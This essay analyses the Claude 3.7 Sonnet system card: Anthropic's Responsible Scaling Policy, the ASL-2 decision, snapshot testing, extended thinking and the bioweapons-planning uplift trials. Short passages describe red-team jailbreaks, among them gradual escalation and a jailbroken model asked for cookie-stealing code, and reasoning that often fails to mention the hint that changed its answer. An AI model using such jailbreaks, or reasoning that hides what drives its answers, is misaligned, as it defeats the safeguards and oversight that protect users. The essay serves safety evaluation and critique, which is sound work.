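# The Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card and its ASL-3 assessment

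## The model, the safety levels and the rule for staying at ASL-2

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a large language model, on 24 February 2025. The launch post, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, presented it as the first "hybrid reasoning model" on the market, meaning that it can answer almost at once or first write out its reasoning step by step. Anthropic made it available on every Claude plan, though without the reasoning mode on the free one, and offered it to developers through its own platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

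Anthropic published the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* alongside the model. A system card is a document in which a developer reports its safety tests and release decision. Anthropic concluded that the model remained "sufficiently far away" from the capabilities that call for its stricter set of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), and released it under the baseline set, ASL-2. The card also contains the phrase "cannot conclusively rule out ASL-3", which refers to only one test, a set of long virology tasks on which the model scored 69.7%.

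That phrase is easy to confuse with something Anthropic wrote three months later about a whole model, Claude Opus 4. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explained that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3 and was applying the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It repeated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been far enough below the ASL-3 threshold. The rule Anthropic was applying explains how the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card could leave a test unresolved and still reach a firm verdict.

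### The policy and its two sets of safeguards

The rule comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's voluntary public commitment to match a model's safeguards to its dangerous capabilities. The first version dates from September 2023. Version 2.0 was in force when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. It took effect on 15 October 2024, and version 2.1 replaced it on 31 March 2025, according to Anthropic's list of versions. The core promise of version 2.0 is that Anthropic will not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures keep the risk below acceptable levels (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2024).

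A Capability Threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the existing safeguards stop being enough. The Required Safeguards are the measures that Anthropic must then have in place. Anthropic groups these measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), an idea it borrowed from laboratory biosafety levels, as its *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) explains. ASL-1 is for systems as limited as a chess-playing bot. Until version 2.0 of the policy, Anthropic used "ASL" for both models and safeguards. The label now applies only to safeguards, so an "ASL-3 model" is, strictly, a model that needs ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic still sometimes uses the label the older way, as in the system card's phrase "ASL-3 capabilities".

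Each level has deployment measures against misuse by people with access to the model, and security measures against theft of the model. For deployment at ASL-2, Anthropic publishes model cards, enforces a usage policy, trains its models to refuse harmful requests, runs automated detection of misuse, filters customers' fine-tuning data, and runs a bounty programme for reports of universal jailbreaks (prompting methods that reliably get past a model's defences). ASL-2 security consists of supplier reviews, visitor logs, network segmentation, disk encryption and similar routine controls, which should stop most opportunistic attackers.

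ASL-3 sets a harder target on both sides. For deployment, Anthropic has to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". That means several layers of defence, so that one layer catches what another lets through, and quick repair when somebody finds a hole. It also means red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, and the testers must show that people with realistic resources are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. In October 2024 Anthropic described the four layers it planned:

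- controls on who gets what kind of access;
- classifiers that screen prompts and answers as they happen;
- slower classifiers that go over the traffic afterwards;
- a rapid-response procedure for new jailbreaks.

The ASL-3 security standard requires Anthropic to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who steals them can run the model without Anthropic's controls. The protection has to work against criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not against a state that targets Anthropic in particular. Anthropic expected meeting this standard to take roughly 5–10% of its staff.

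### The CBRN threshold

Version 2.0 has two Capability Thresholds. One is for models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. The other, which the biology tests in the card address, is for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic defined it as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in a science or engineering subject, "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons". A model that reaches it needs both the deployment and the security standards of ASL-3. The company's reasoning was that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to do this sort of damage, with no clear reason to expect defences to improve in step. (Anthropic later renamed the threshold CBRN-3, and Anthropic (2026) treats even Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model of October 2026, as meeting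 its successor, CB-1.)

An appendix to the same policy words the threshold differently, as help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" such weapons. Read literally, the appendix is stricter, because help with any one of the three would be enough, whereas the main definition requires help with both getting a weapon and using it. Anthropic used the main definition in the card. In a footnote to the policy, it also said that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold and that it kept a private list of CBRN capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards.

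The appendix defines the comparison as between what would-be attackers could achieve with full access to the model and what they could achieve with the online resources available in 2023. Anthropic assumes that the attackers start without specialist expertise but have funding and up to a year to spend. In a footnote, it acknowledges that this comparison is hard to make in practice.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. In this card it is a ratio of average scores. In one of Anthropic's planning trials, for example, participants without a model averaged 24% and participants with a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 50%, an uplift of about 2.1.

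Anthropic chose 2023 as the baseline to measure how much risk the current generation of models creates relative to a world that had only the tools of that time. Matching its predecessor therefore doesn't count in a model's favor. Several of the card's tests compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These comparisons help show the trend, but both models could in principle be far from the 2023 baseline.

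### Who might do what

The definition doesn't specify which weapons or what kind of help the tests should cover. Anthropic settled this in the card with a threat model, which describes who might do harm and how. Anthropic focused on the biological risks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics. It ran no evaluations of its own specifically on chemical risk and drew on analysis by the UK and US government AI institutes. For nuclear and radiological risk, it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shares only high-level metrics and guidance with the company. Almost all the evidence published in the card for this threshold is about biological risk.

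The route that worried Anthropic has many steps for a determined person with basic training to get through. Each step takes knowledge and skill and often fails, and one or more are bottlenecks. Anthropic therefore mainly wanted to know whether the model could guide someone through the whole sequence, rather than whether it would reveal one dangerous fact in response to a single prompt.

A model that helps a little with every step of a long project can greatly raise the chance of success. To take an invented example, if a project has ten steps and a novice has an 80% chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11%. If a model raises the chance at every step to 90%, the total rises to about 35%. But if one of the ten steps is a bottleneck that the novice passes only 5% of the time, and the model does not help with it, the total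 cannot exceed 5%, however good the advice on the other nine. This is why it matters so much, in the card's results, whether a plan still contains an error that would make it fail.

### The assessment

Anthropic first ran a smaller check to decide whether a model needed the full assessment, which it did if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to go through one. Either of two criteria was enough. The first was a gain of 4x or more in "Effective Compute" on automated tests in the relevant fields. Effective Compute expresses a gain in performance as the extra training compute that would have produced it. A model that is 4x ahead does as well as the old one would have done with four times the training compute, whether the developer used that much or found better algorithms. The second criterion was six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation (the prompting, tools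 and repeated attempts that bring out a model's full ability). Anthropic used elapsed time because it had no way of measuring those gains directly.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order a full assessment at their discretion. A model that met none of these conditions needed no further testing. The first version of the policy set the interval at three months. Anthropic lengthened it after finding that teams were sacrificing the quality of tests to run them often.

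A model that qualified went on to the comprehensive assessment, which Anthropic hoped to finish, including the decision, within about a month. Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". This case had to allow for later improvements, because a model may be harmless when tested, but customers can fine-tune it, or someone may steal it and improve it over the following months with techniques that a moderately resourced group could use. The case had four parts.

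The first was the threat model. Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had mapped the most likely and most consequential routes to harm, and that no untested route carried substantial risk. The second claim is hard to prove because it covers routes the company has not thought of.

The evaluations then had to give strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Anthropic also had to explain the results, check that low scores reflected the model's limits and not badly built tests, and include any findings it had from outside partners. In the card, ruling out a threshold means showing that the model is sufficiently far below it. For the AI research threshold, for instance, Anthropic used 42 software problems that would take an engineer more than an hour, and set the line at solving half of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 23% on average, which counted towards ruling that threshold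 out. Ruling in a threshold means getting a result that by itself indicates that the model has reached it, as a score above 80% on the virology tasks would have done.

A test that is good for one of these purposes may be useless for the other. Anthropic noted that a model that fails most of its suite of AI research tasks is unlikely to speed up AI research greatly, but that passing them doesn't show that a model can. A high score therefore only removes one reason to think the model lacks that ability.

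The third part was elicitation. A capable model can score low if the prompts are poor or if the tested version refuses to answer. Anthropic therefore had to assume that attackers might jailbreak the model or steal its weights, and to test versions without the safety training that could hide an ability. It also had to consider how much a realistic attacker could improve the model's performance with fine-tuning, expert prompting and supporting software.

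In the last step, Anthropic had to forecast informally how much elicitation techniques might improve before the next round of testing and how the model would then perform on the same tasks. The policy describes such forecasts as open research questions and as not yet reliable enough for judgments about risk.

### The decision, and who has to prove what

Anthropic's staff then reported the findings in a Capability Report, in which they had to make an affirmative case that the model was sufficiently far from the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, at that time co-founder Jared Kaplan, decided whether the case succeeded. Before deploying the model, they had to share their decision and the report with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

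If the case succeeded, the model stayed at ASL-2. If it only just succeeded, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual 4x until ASL-3 measures were ready. If it failed, Anthropic had committed to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", which meant moving to the ASL-3 safeguards and checking that the model did not need ASL-4.

Version 2.0 therefore required the company to show that a model was safe. Suppose a model's test results are ambiguous, but nobody has seen it bring a novice near a working weapon. If stronger safeguards required proof of danger, the model would be released under ASL-2. Under version 2.0 it gets ASL-3, because nobody has shown that it is far enough below the threshold. Anthropic expected this situation, and described in a footnote a possibly long period in which its models would not be demonstrably close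 to a threshold but it still could not rule out the risk to its own satisfaction. Claude Opus 4 was the first model it placed under ASL-3 for this reason.

The showing required to stay at ASL-2 is about the model and rests on all the evidence together, so one inconclusive test does not make it fail. Anthropic could therefore write "cannot conclusively rule out" about the virology tasks and "sufficiently far away" about Claude 3.7 Sonnet without breaking its own rule.

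In February 2025 Anthropic reported significant progress towards ASL-3 but had not yet put a model under it. If it had failed to show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could stay at ASL-2, it would have needed interim measures that gave the same level of assurance as ASL-3, such as blocking some answers or sending questions on certain subjects to a weaker model. If those measures were not adequate, it would have had to withdraw the model. It would also have had to pause the training of any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security standard was in place. The two people who judged the case ran the company that would have faced these consequences. This is a good reason to look closely at the evidence they had, though it does not show that they judged wrongly.

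A second weakness, which seems more serious, is that the rule sets out who has to prove what but not how much proof is enough. It attaches no number to "sufficiently". The first version of the policy relied on evaluations that Anthropic specified beforehand, with a safety buffer of 6x between the model under test and the threshold. Version 2.0 dropped both. Anthropic argued that tests fixed in advance can miss new risks or turn out too cautious, that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one, and that the science of evaluation was not yet advanced enough to determine how big a buffer should be. The point about changing tests is fair. But without a stated margin, an outsider can't tell at what point Anthropic's case would have failed. In the card, Anthropic published cut-offs for most of the individual biology tests and withheld some thresholds and results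 as sensitive, but it gave no cut-off for the tests taken together.

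## How the model was tested, and the part played by extended thinking

Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet at several points during its training, which was a new approach for the company. Anthropic wanted to see how the abilities related to catastrophic risk developed as training went on. It also wanted time to adapt its tests to extended thinking, the model's new reasoning mode. The company tested six snapshots, which are versions of the model saved at particular points in training:

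- an early snapshot with minimal fine-tuning (Claude 3.7 Sonnet Early);
- two "helpful-only" previews, which lack the harmlessness safeguards that make a model refuse (H-only V1 and V2);
- two release candidates (Preview V3.1 and V3.3);
- the final model that Anthropic released.

Where possible, Anthropic tested each snapshot both with and without extended thinking. It generally repeated every test on every snapshot, but prioritized later ones because they were more like the model it would release. The system card for the later Claude Sonnet 4.6 still has a section on "iterative model evaluations."

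### Two sets of scores

Some snapshots did better on the CBRN tests, others on the cyber or autonomy tests. The final capability report includes the highest scores that any version reached, while the public card lists the final model's scores unless otherwise noted.

Anthropic called it conservative to use the highest scores, and the choice fits a policy that has to cover the theft of the model's weights. If the released model did worse on a test than an earlier snapshot that did well, it may still have the ability, and a thief could recover it with some fine-tuning.

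Taking the maximum also pushes the figures up by chance. If all six snapshots are equally able and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of five points, the highest of the six will be about six points too high on average. The report also combined the best results of different snapshots, so the model it described was at least as capable as any that Anthropic had trained.

Readers of the card therefore see milder numbers than the decision-makers saw. Anthropic had a fair reason to publish the final model's results, since that is the model the public can use. But outsiders can't tell how close the best snapshot came to any of the cut-offs.

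It is also hard to tell which version of the model produced some of the published biology scores. Anthropic used helpful-only models for the CBRN tests "when available", and the final model is not helpful-only. For the cyber tests, the company said it ran both kinds. The difference hardly matters for harmless questions about laboratory methods, but a model that refuses to answer questions about weapons could look less knowledgeable than it is.

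### The trials that Anthropic did not repeat

Anthropic ran its human uplift trials on earlier snapshots of the model and did not repeat them on the final version. Participants had 12 hours over two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some of them with help from the model. Anthropic then checked that the final model's results on all the automated tests "fell within the distribution of the earlier model snapshot" that the participants had used.

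Such trials are slow and expensive because they need recruits, two days of their time, and specialists to grade the plans. They were also rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one for Anthropic's next generation of models, with groups of 8 to 10 people, and none for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The check assumes that two snapshots that do equally well on their own will help people equally well. Some evidence supports this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about the same on an automated virology test and did about equally well in the uplift trials. All the snapshots came from the training of one model, so a sudden jump between them would be surprising. The participants also had a version without safeguards, which probably revealed more about weapons than the released model would.

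However, people's results with a model also depend on things that automated tests don't score, such as whether the model notices a mistake in the user's plan or keeps track of a long conversation. Anthropic reported one such improvement, finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could sustain longer interactions on end-to-end tasks. More fine-tuning could change these behaviors without affecting multiple-choice scores.

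Some of the automated tests could hardly have registered an improvement anyway. A test is saturated when models score so high on it that it can no longer tell them apart or rule anything out. Anthropic considered LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory skills, saturated for deciding the safety level. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the research organisation Epoch AI found that most publicly described multiple-choice benchmarks for biological risk are also saturated. When two versions both score near the top of a test, equal scores are weak evidence that they are equally able.

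The check may also have left out some of the most relevant evidence. It covered automated tests, whereas outside experts graded the bioweapons knowledge questions by hand. It also excluded the long questioning of the model by experts from the consultancy Deloitte. They found Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes more accurate and relevant than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the two had scored about the same on the virology questions. So at least one of the automated scores can fail to reflect a difference that specialists notice in conversation.

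Anthropic did not publish the width of the distribution it used. If the earlier snapshot's scores varied a lot from run to run, a noticeably better final model could still have scored within that range.

Repeating the trial might not have settled the matter. Participants in one trial averaged 50% ± 21% with the model, and that much variation would make a modest difference between two snapshots hard to detect. A modest difference would also not have changed the verdict. Anthropic considered the risk acceptable if assisted participants scored less than 2.8 times as high as unaided ones. The unaided group in that trial averaged 24%, so the assisted group would have had to average about 67% to reach that threshold. The automated tests would probably have detected a change that large, though not certainly, because scores on many of them were already near the maximum. I would therefore treat the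 check as decent evidence against a large change but very little evidence against a small one.

### Getting the most out of the model

The Responsible Scaling Policy required elicitation to include at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and refusing less. In the biology tests, Anthropic used helpful-only models where it had them. For the automated tests, it gave the model various tools and ran it in agent software, which lets a model work through a task in steps and act on the results. Testers also read the model's failures, wrote new prompts to address them and tried again.

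Anthropic also used extended thinking and best-of-N sampling in all its CBRN evaluations. In best-of-N sampling, the model answers the same question N times and the testers keep the best answer. For example, if a model gets a problem right one time in ten, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts is right is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

How closely this resembles real misuse depends on who picks the best answer. A grader with an answer key can always spot the one correct attempt, but a novice with ten conflicting answers can't. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) describes ways to choose without a key, such as taking the most common answer or having a second model score the attempts. With the equivalent of 256 attempts per question, a trained scoring model and up to 64,000 tokens of thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard questions in biology,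 chemistry and physics. For the biology safety tests, Anthropic didn't report the number of attempts (N) or how it chose the best answer. If the graders used an answer key, the scores overstate what a novice would get from the model, so they err on the side of caution.

Other choices may have kept scores down. Anthropic ran LAB-Bench without the search or bioinformatics tools that a real user could have. It also describes no fine-tuning for the biology tasks, although under the policy it was supposed to consider what attackers might gain from such fine-tuning.

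Thin reporting like this is common. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked later reports from three developers against a list of reporting criteria. For any one test, the Claude Opus 4 report fully or partly met at most 11 of 23 criteria, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro report met at most 5 of 19.

### How extended thinking works

Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train the model to think at length. In this method, a model makes many attempts and the training rewards the better ones. In extended thinking mode, the model first works through the problem in tokens (words or pieces of words), then writes its answer. Users can switch the mode on or off, and the same model answers either way. Developers can set a budget, the maximum number of tokens the model may use for thinking. A line in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation,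 sets this maximum.

Anthropic found that the model usually used fewer thinking tokens than its budget allowed. On mathematics questions, accuracy rose logarithmically with the number of thinking tokens, so each doubling added roughly the same number of points. Such gains make extended thinking relevant to safety testing. If the same curve held for planning a biological weapon, anyone could make the model more dangerous by paying for more tokens.

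### What thinking added in biology

Anthropic forecast in the system card that its next model might need ASL-3 safeguards. The biology results give little evidence that extended thinking, the most visible new feature of the release, had brought Claude 3.7 Sonnet closer to the ASL-3 threshold.

Anthropic tested the model on four LAB-Bench tasks with different lengths of thinking: reading figures (FigQA), finding errors in laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA), working with DNA and protein sequences (SeqQA) and planning DNA cloning (CloningScenarios). Longer thinking improved the results only on ProtocolQA. Step-by-step reasoning may explain part of this, since it can help a model find an error in a protocol but not see a figure better. But planning a cloning procedure also takes several steps, and longer thinking did not help there.

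Even so, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on all four tasks. On three of them, the gain probably came from something other than longer thinking. The obvious candidate is the upgraded underlying model, which *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7* points out was released together with the new reasoning mode.

Results on the weapons-knowledge questions were similar. The outside graders observed that thinking often did not seem to improve the answers, and that the answers were much like those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Such questions depend largely on knowing facts that a model is unlikely to work out by reasoning. Anthropic cautioned that hand grading made these results somewhat variable.

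There is some evidence that extended thinking helps in biology more generally. In *SciHorizon* (2025), a general science benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 65.99 in the life sciences with thinking and 61.90 without it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.12, so the new model beat the old one only when it was thinking. The four-point gap between the two modes is small, and the benchmark does not test help with weapons.

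Comparing the model with extended thinking on and off shows what it loses when it can't reason at length before answering, but not the full effect of training it to reason that way. Reinforcement learning on long reasoning may also have improved its short answers, and no test in the card separates that effect from the rest of the upgrade.

The larger gap is that Anthropic published no comparison with and without extended thinking for the tests closest to the threat model, namely the uplift trials and the long virology tasks. The model scored too high on the virology tasks to rule out ASL-3. Reasoning may have mattered a good deal on those tasks, since they require the model to get many steps right in a row.

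Even so, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no extended thinking mode, did about as well as its successor in the uplift trials, on the virology questions and on the weapons-knowledge questions. If reasoning had been the main source of the concern, the new model should have done clearly better on at least one of these. Anthropic based the forecast on its recent CBRN testing, and also noted better performance in all domains and some uplift in the trials. It did not attribute the concern to reasoning.

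### Showing the reasoning to users

Anthropic chose to show users the model's thinking so that they could check how it reached an answer and researchers could study the process. But it acknowledged that, anecdotally, seeing a model's reasoning may make it easier to work out how to jailbreak the model. Visible reasoning might also reduce the computation needed to develop an attack, because attackers would learn more from each query.

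Anthropic's testers looked for harmful content in the thinking, in the final answer and in any reasoning they could get the model to write elsewhere. They used jailbreaks that had worked in earlier rounds or variations on them, such as starting with harmless questions and slowly moving towards harmful ones. They ran every test with thinking on and off. The final answers broke Anthropic's rules about equally often in both modes, and the thinking contained harmful content less often than the answers did.

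This is good evidence that thinking did not make the model easier to misuse with known techniques. It is weaker evidence about the risk of showing the thinking to users, because overall rates do not measure how often the thinking contains something harmful that the answer leaves out. Comparing the two modes also does not show whether an attacker who studies the reasoning over many attempts gets better at writing jailbreaks.

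Anthropic built a safeguard for the first of these problems. A classifier, a smaller program trained to recognise harmful content, checks the thinking as the model produces it. When it flags something, the system encrypts the rest of the thinking and shows the user a message that it is not available. The model continues, because harmful material in its reasoning may still lead to a harmless answer. Anthropic expected this encryption to be rare.

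In one of the card's examples, a user asks a jailbroken model for code to steal login cookies from a website's visitors. The classifier cuts off the thinking just before the code, which would otherwise appear there in full, but the answer still follows. So the encryption protects only the thinking, and Anthropic has to rely on the model's training and other classifiers to keep the answer safe.

The benefit of displaying the reasoning was also smaller than it might seem, because the reasoning often leaves out what decided the answer. Anthropic gave the model multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, kept the cases in which the hint changed its answer, and counted how often the reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, it did so in 30% of these cases on one question set and 19% on another.

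Anthropic left open the option of displaying thinking differently in later models, and it did so with Claude 4. According to Anthropic's developer page *Extended thinking*, users of the Claude 4 models receive a summary of the thinking, but the full thinking counts towards the token budget.

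## The bioweapons planning trials

In the planning trials, Anthropic measured what people could do with the model's help. This is closer to the wording of the CBRN threshold than most of the card's biology tests, which measured what the model could do alone. Participants who had the model's help scored about 2.1 times as high on average as those without it, below the 2.8 times that Anthropic considered acceptable. Every plan in both groups also contained at least one critical failure, an error that would by itself make the real attempt fail.

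Both findings support keeping the model at ASL-2. The ratio is harder to interpret, despite looking more exact, because it depends on a marking scheme that Anthropic has not published.

### The design

Each participant had 12 hours, spread over two days, to write a detailed plan covering the whole process of acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only "basic internet resources", while the test group also had a version of the model without its safeguards. Participants could use any software but received no coaching in how to use it. Deloitte then graded the plans against a detailed rubric that gave points for the key steps.

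Anthropic later explained why it compares the model with the internet in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), arguing that a model's usefulness has to be measured against the most accessible alternative. Anyone can already search the web, so a plan that a person could have put together with a search engine should not be attributed to the model. Anthropic also noted that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and that a website can't help a reader who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar process. A capable model could point to the reliable sources and answer questions as they come up.

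Sepal, a contractor, supplied some of the participants, and the rest were Anthropic employees. In its summary Anthropic called the participants in one study "novices", but it did not describe their education, although the threshold is about people with basic technical training. Employees are odd stand-ins for attackers because they probably know better than most people how to get good answers out of Claude, but including them helps check whether that skill affects the results. If it mattered a great deal, the employees should have gained much more from the model than the outsiders did.

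This comparison isolates the model's contribution only if the two groups are otherwise alike. Anthropic called the trials "controlled" but did not say whether it assigned people to groups at random. In a small trial, two or three strong biologists in one group can shift its average noticeably. Anthropic also did not say whether Deloitte's graders knew which plans came from people with the model. Participants knew whether they had the model, so some in the control group may have tried less hard.

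The number of trials is also unclear. Anthropic wrote of "two controlled trials" and, a few lines later, of "multiple trials" on various snapshots of the model. It published one pair of averages for each pool, from an unidentified snapshot that was not the final model.

The trials also differed from the scenario in the Responsible Scaling Policy, where attackers have up to a year and the comparison is with the online resources of 2023. With months to read, the control group could probably have found some of what the model supplied immediately, which would shrink the gap. But the people with the model would also have improved by asking more questions and revising their plans, and it is unclear which effect would be larger. The control group also used a newer internet than that of 2023. If this made any difference, it raised the control scores and made the uplift look smaller than it would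 under the policy's comparison.

### The scores

Anthropic published the averages below and an overall uplift of about 2.1x. The last two columns are calculated from those averages and do not appear in the card.

| Participants | Average without the model | Average with the model | Ratio | Assisted average needed for 2.8x | Largest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% | 2.1x | 67% | 4.2x |
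| Anthropic staff | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% | 2.1x | 76% | 3.7x |

Staff scored slightly higher than outsiders both with and without the model, but the uplift ratio was the same in both pools. Familiarity with Claude therefore does not seem to have affected the uplift much, and the agreement makes it less likely that an unlucky division of participants produced the result in either pool.

Scores also varied more among people with access to the model, with the spread roughly doubling along with the average. Some people may have benefited far more than others, but the spread would also double if the model doubled everyone's score.

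One Anthropic employee scored 91%, almost certainly using the model, since the staff without it averaged 27%. That is well above the 80% average that Anthropic had chosen as a sign of ASL-3 capabilities. The score was probably within the normal range for assisted employees. If "± 20%" is a standard deviation and the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the best of ten people should score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, or about 88%. On the same assumptions, about one in eight assisted employees, and one in thirteen of Sepal's assisted participants, would score at least 80%.

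Anthropic applied its thresholds to averages, which is a limitation because the people who get furthest in trying to build a weapon are unlikely to be average. A model that takes the typical user from 27% to 57% and the best user to 91% may be more worrying than one that takes everybody to 60%, even though the second has the higher average.

The highest-scoring plan from a participant with the model scored 91% but would still have failed. According to Anthropic, it included "critical mistakes", and no participant produced a convincing plan without a critical failure. A plan can score highly and still fail because a rubric gives credit for each correct part, whereas a real attempt needs all the essential parts to be right at once.

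How reassuring this result is depends on how many critical failures there were and whether the planner could have found them. A plan with one fatal error is much closer to working than a plan with eight. Anthropic charted the number of critical failures for the next generation of models, but for Claude 3.7 Sonnet it reported only that no participant avoided them. The participants also could not test any part of their plans. An attacker with a year might discover an error when a step fails and correct it, if the failure is visible and there are materials for another attempt, but other errors could stay hidden until the end.

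Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already provided about as much uplift. Anthropic mentions a 2023 experiment with a similar design, which found no statistically significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with language models and plans that they wrote with only the internet. The participants, tasks and marking were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models went from no measurable help with planning to about a doubling of scores in a little over a year.

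### The thresholds and where they came from

Anthropic judged the trials by four numbers. Two of them concern the average score of the people with the model:

- an average of 80% would indicate ASL-3 capabilities;
- scores below 50% would suggest that several key steps were wrong.

The other two concern the uplift in a "real-world" trial:

- 5x or more would mean significant additional risk;
- 2.8x or less would keep the risk at an acceptable level.

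Anthropic pre-registered the 80% threshold, so it could not change the threshold after seeing the results. Sepal's participants averaged exactly 50% and the employees 57%. Both averages are well below 80%, but that only means the trial did not rule ASL-3 in. Anthropic attached no conclusion to scores from 50% to 80%, so the case for ruling ASL-3 out depends on the uplift limit of 2.8x.

Anthropic did not describe the uplift limits as pre-registered. It attributed them to "further threat analysis", which leaves open whether it chose them before or after it had the scores. A company that picks a limit after seeing a ratio of 2.1x could choose a convenient one without intending to. There is no evidence that this happened. Anthropic kept both numbers for its next models even though Claude Opus 4 came much closer to the limit, which is some evidence against it.

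Anthropic has never explained how it arrived at 5x and 2.8x. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card states that Anthropic's best estimates of how test results translate into real-world uplift "rely on a probabilistic model", presumably the source of the limits, but Anthropic published neither the model nor its inputs. The Claude 4 system card repeats the two numbers, again with only a reference to Anthropic's threat analysis.

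In that later card, Anthropic also gave an alternative to the 5x limit, "raw uplift ≥ 0.8", without defining it. Epoch AI, which also found the origin of the thresholds unclear, suggested that raw uplift may be the gain from the model divided by the score with the model. On that definition, a ratio of 5x gives (5 − 1) / 5, which is exactly 0.8. The second threshold is therefore probably the first in another form, but this doesn't explain where either came from.

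GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* contains the kind of reasoning that could produce such a limit. It uses a simple model to convert test results into the chance of an attack, drawing on historical cases, expert estimates and forecasts from comparable events. The model starts with the share of people who could succeed. If AI systems raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them to plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. GovAI equates this with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year.

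The numbers are uncertain, but readers can see and dispute each assumption. With a model like this, a developer could state how much additional risk it would accept and calculate the largest effect its system could have without exceeding that amount. Anthropic presumably did something similar, but it disclosed neither its starting probability nor the risk it considered acceptable. A limit such as 2.8x means little without the starting probability, because multiplying a one-in-a-million chance by 2.8 adds far less risk than multiplying a one-in-ten chance by 2.8.

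Some secrecy is understandable because a rubric for weapon plans is partly a guide to making them. Epoch AI accepted this but pointed out that developers also leave out details that seem harmless, such as the range of possible scores. The size of the groups is another such detail. Anthropic did publish limits that outsiders can criticise, whereas Epoch AI found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had given no clear risk threshold for any single evaluation.

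### Why nobody could have reached 5x

If scores are capped at 100%, a group that averages 24% without the model can improve by a factor of at most about 4.2 (100 / 24). For the employees, who averaged 27% without it, the maximum is about 3.7. Even if everyone with the model had written a perfect plan, the uplift would have been below the 5x that Anthropic called significant additional risk.

Epoch AI noticed the same problem in the trial for the next generation of models, where a control average of 25% implied a target of 125%. It noted that the numbers could make sense if scores can exceed 100%, since Anthropic never specified the range. That seems unlikely, because Anthropic reports the scores as percentages and cites 91% as a notable high score, but if they can, the calculations above don't hold.

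A better explanation is that Anthropic defined both limits, including the 5x figure, for a "real-world" trial rather than a written test. In a real-world trial, people would presumably attempt the actual task. If only two in a hundred succeed without a model, there is room for five times as many to succeed with one. Anthropic then adopted "a similar uplift threshold" for the written trials and called this conservative because they leave out factors such as hands-on skill, access to materials and the attacker's persistence. A model that doubles the quality of a plan may therefore improve a real project by less than that.

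Anthropic's reasoning is sound, but it covers only how moving the limits to a scale with a ceiling makes them stricter. The move also has the opposite effect, because the ceiling holds the ratio down however much the model helps.

The 5x threshold was unreachable, but this did not affect the verdict because Anthropic relied on 2.8x. The assisted groups could have reached 2.8x with average scores of 67% and 76%, both below the pre-registered 80% that indicates ASL-3. An assisted group would therefore have exceeded the uplift limit before reaching that score.

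The two targets differ only because the employees did better without the model. Because the limit is a ratio, a higher control group score makes it harder to exceed. If the control group averaged 36%, even perfect plans from the participants using the model would give less than 2.8x, so no model could exceed the limit. This would matter if ordinary internet tools improved, for instance because search engines started to answer questions themselves. Anthropic's policy avoids the problem on paper by fixing the comparison at 2023, but a trial has to recreate that comparison with present-day participants.

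### The statistical margin

A small trial can produce an uplift of 2.1x by chance even when the true uplift is above the 2.8x limit. Because Anthropic bears the burden of proof, the high end of the plausible range for the true uplift should be compared with the limit.

Calculating that range requires the number of people in each group and the meaning of "±", neither of which Anthropic published. There are hints that the groups were small. Anthropic called its biology trials "small, controlled studies" in *Strategic warning for AI risk*, a post from March 2025, and it used groups of 8 to 10 for the next models.

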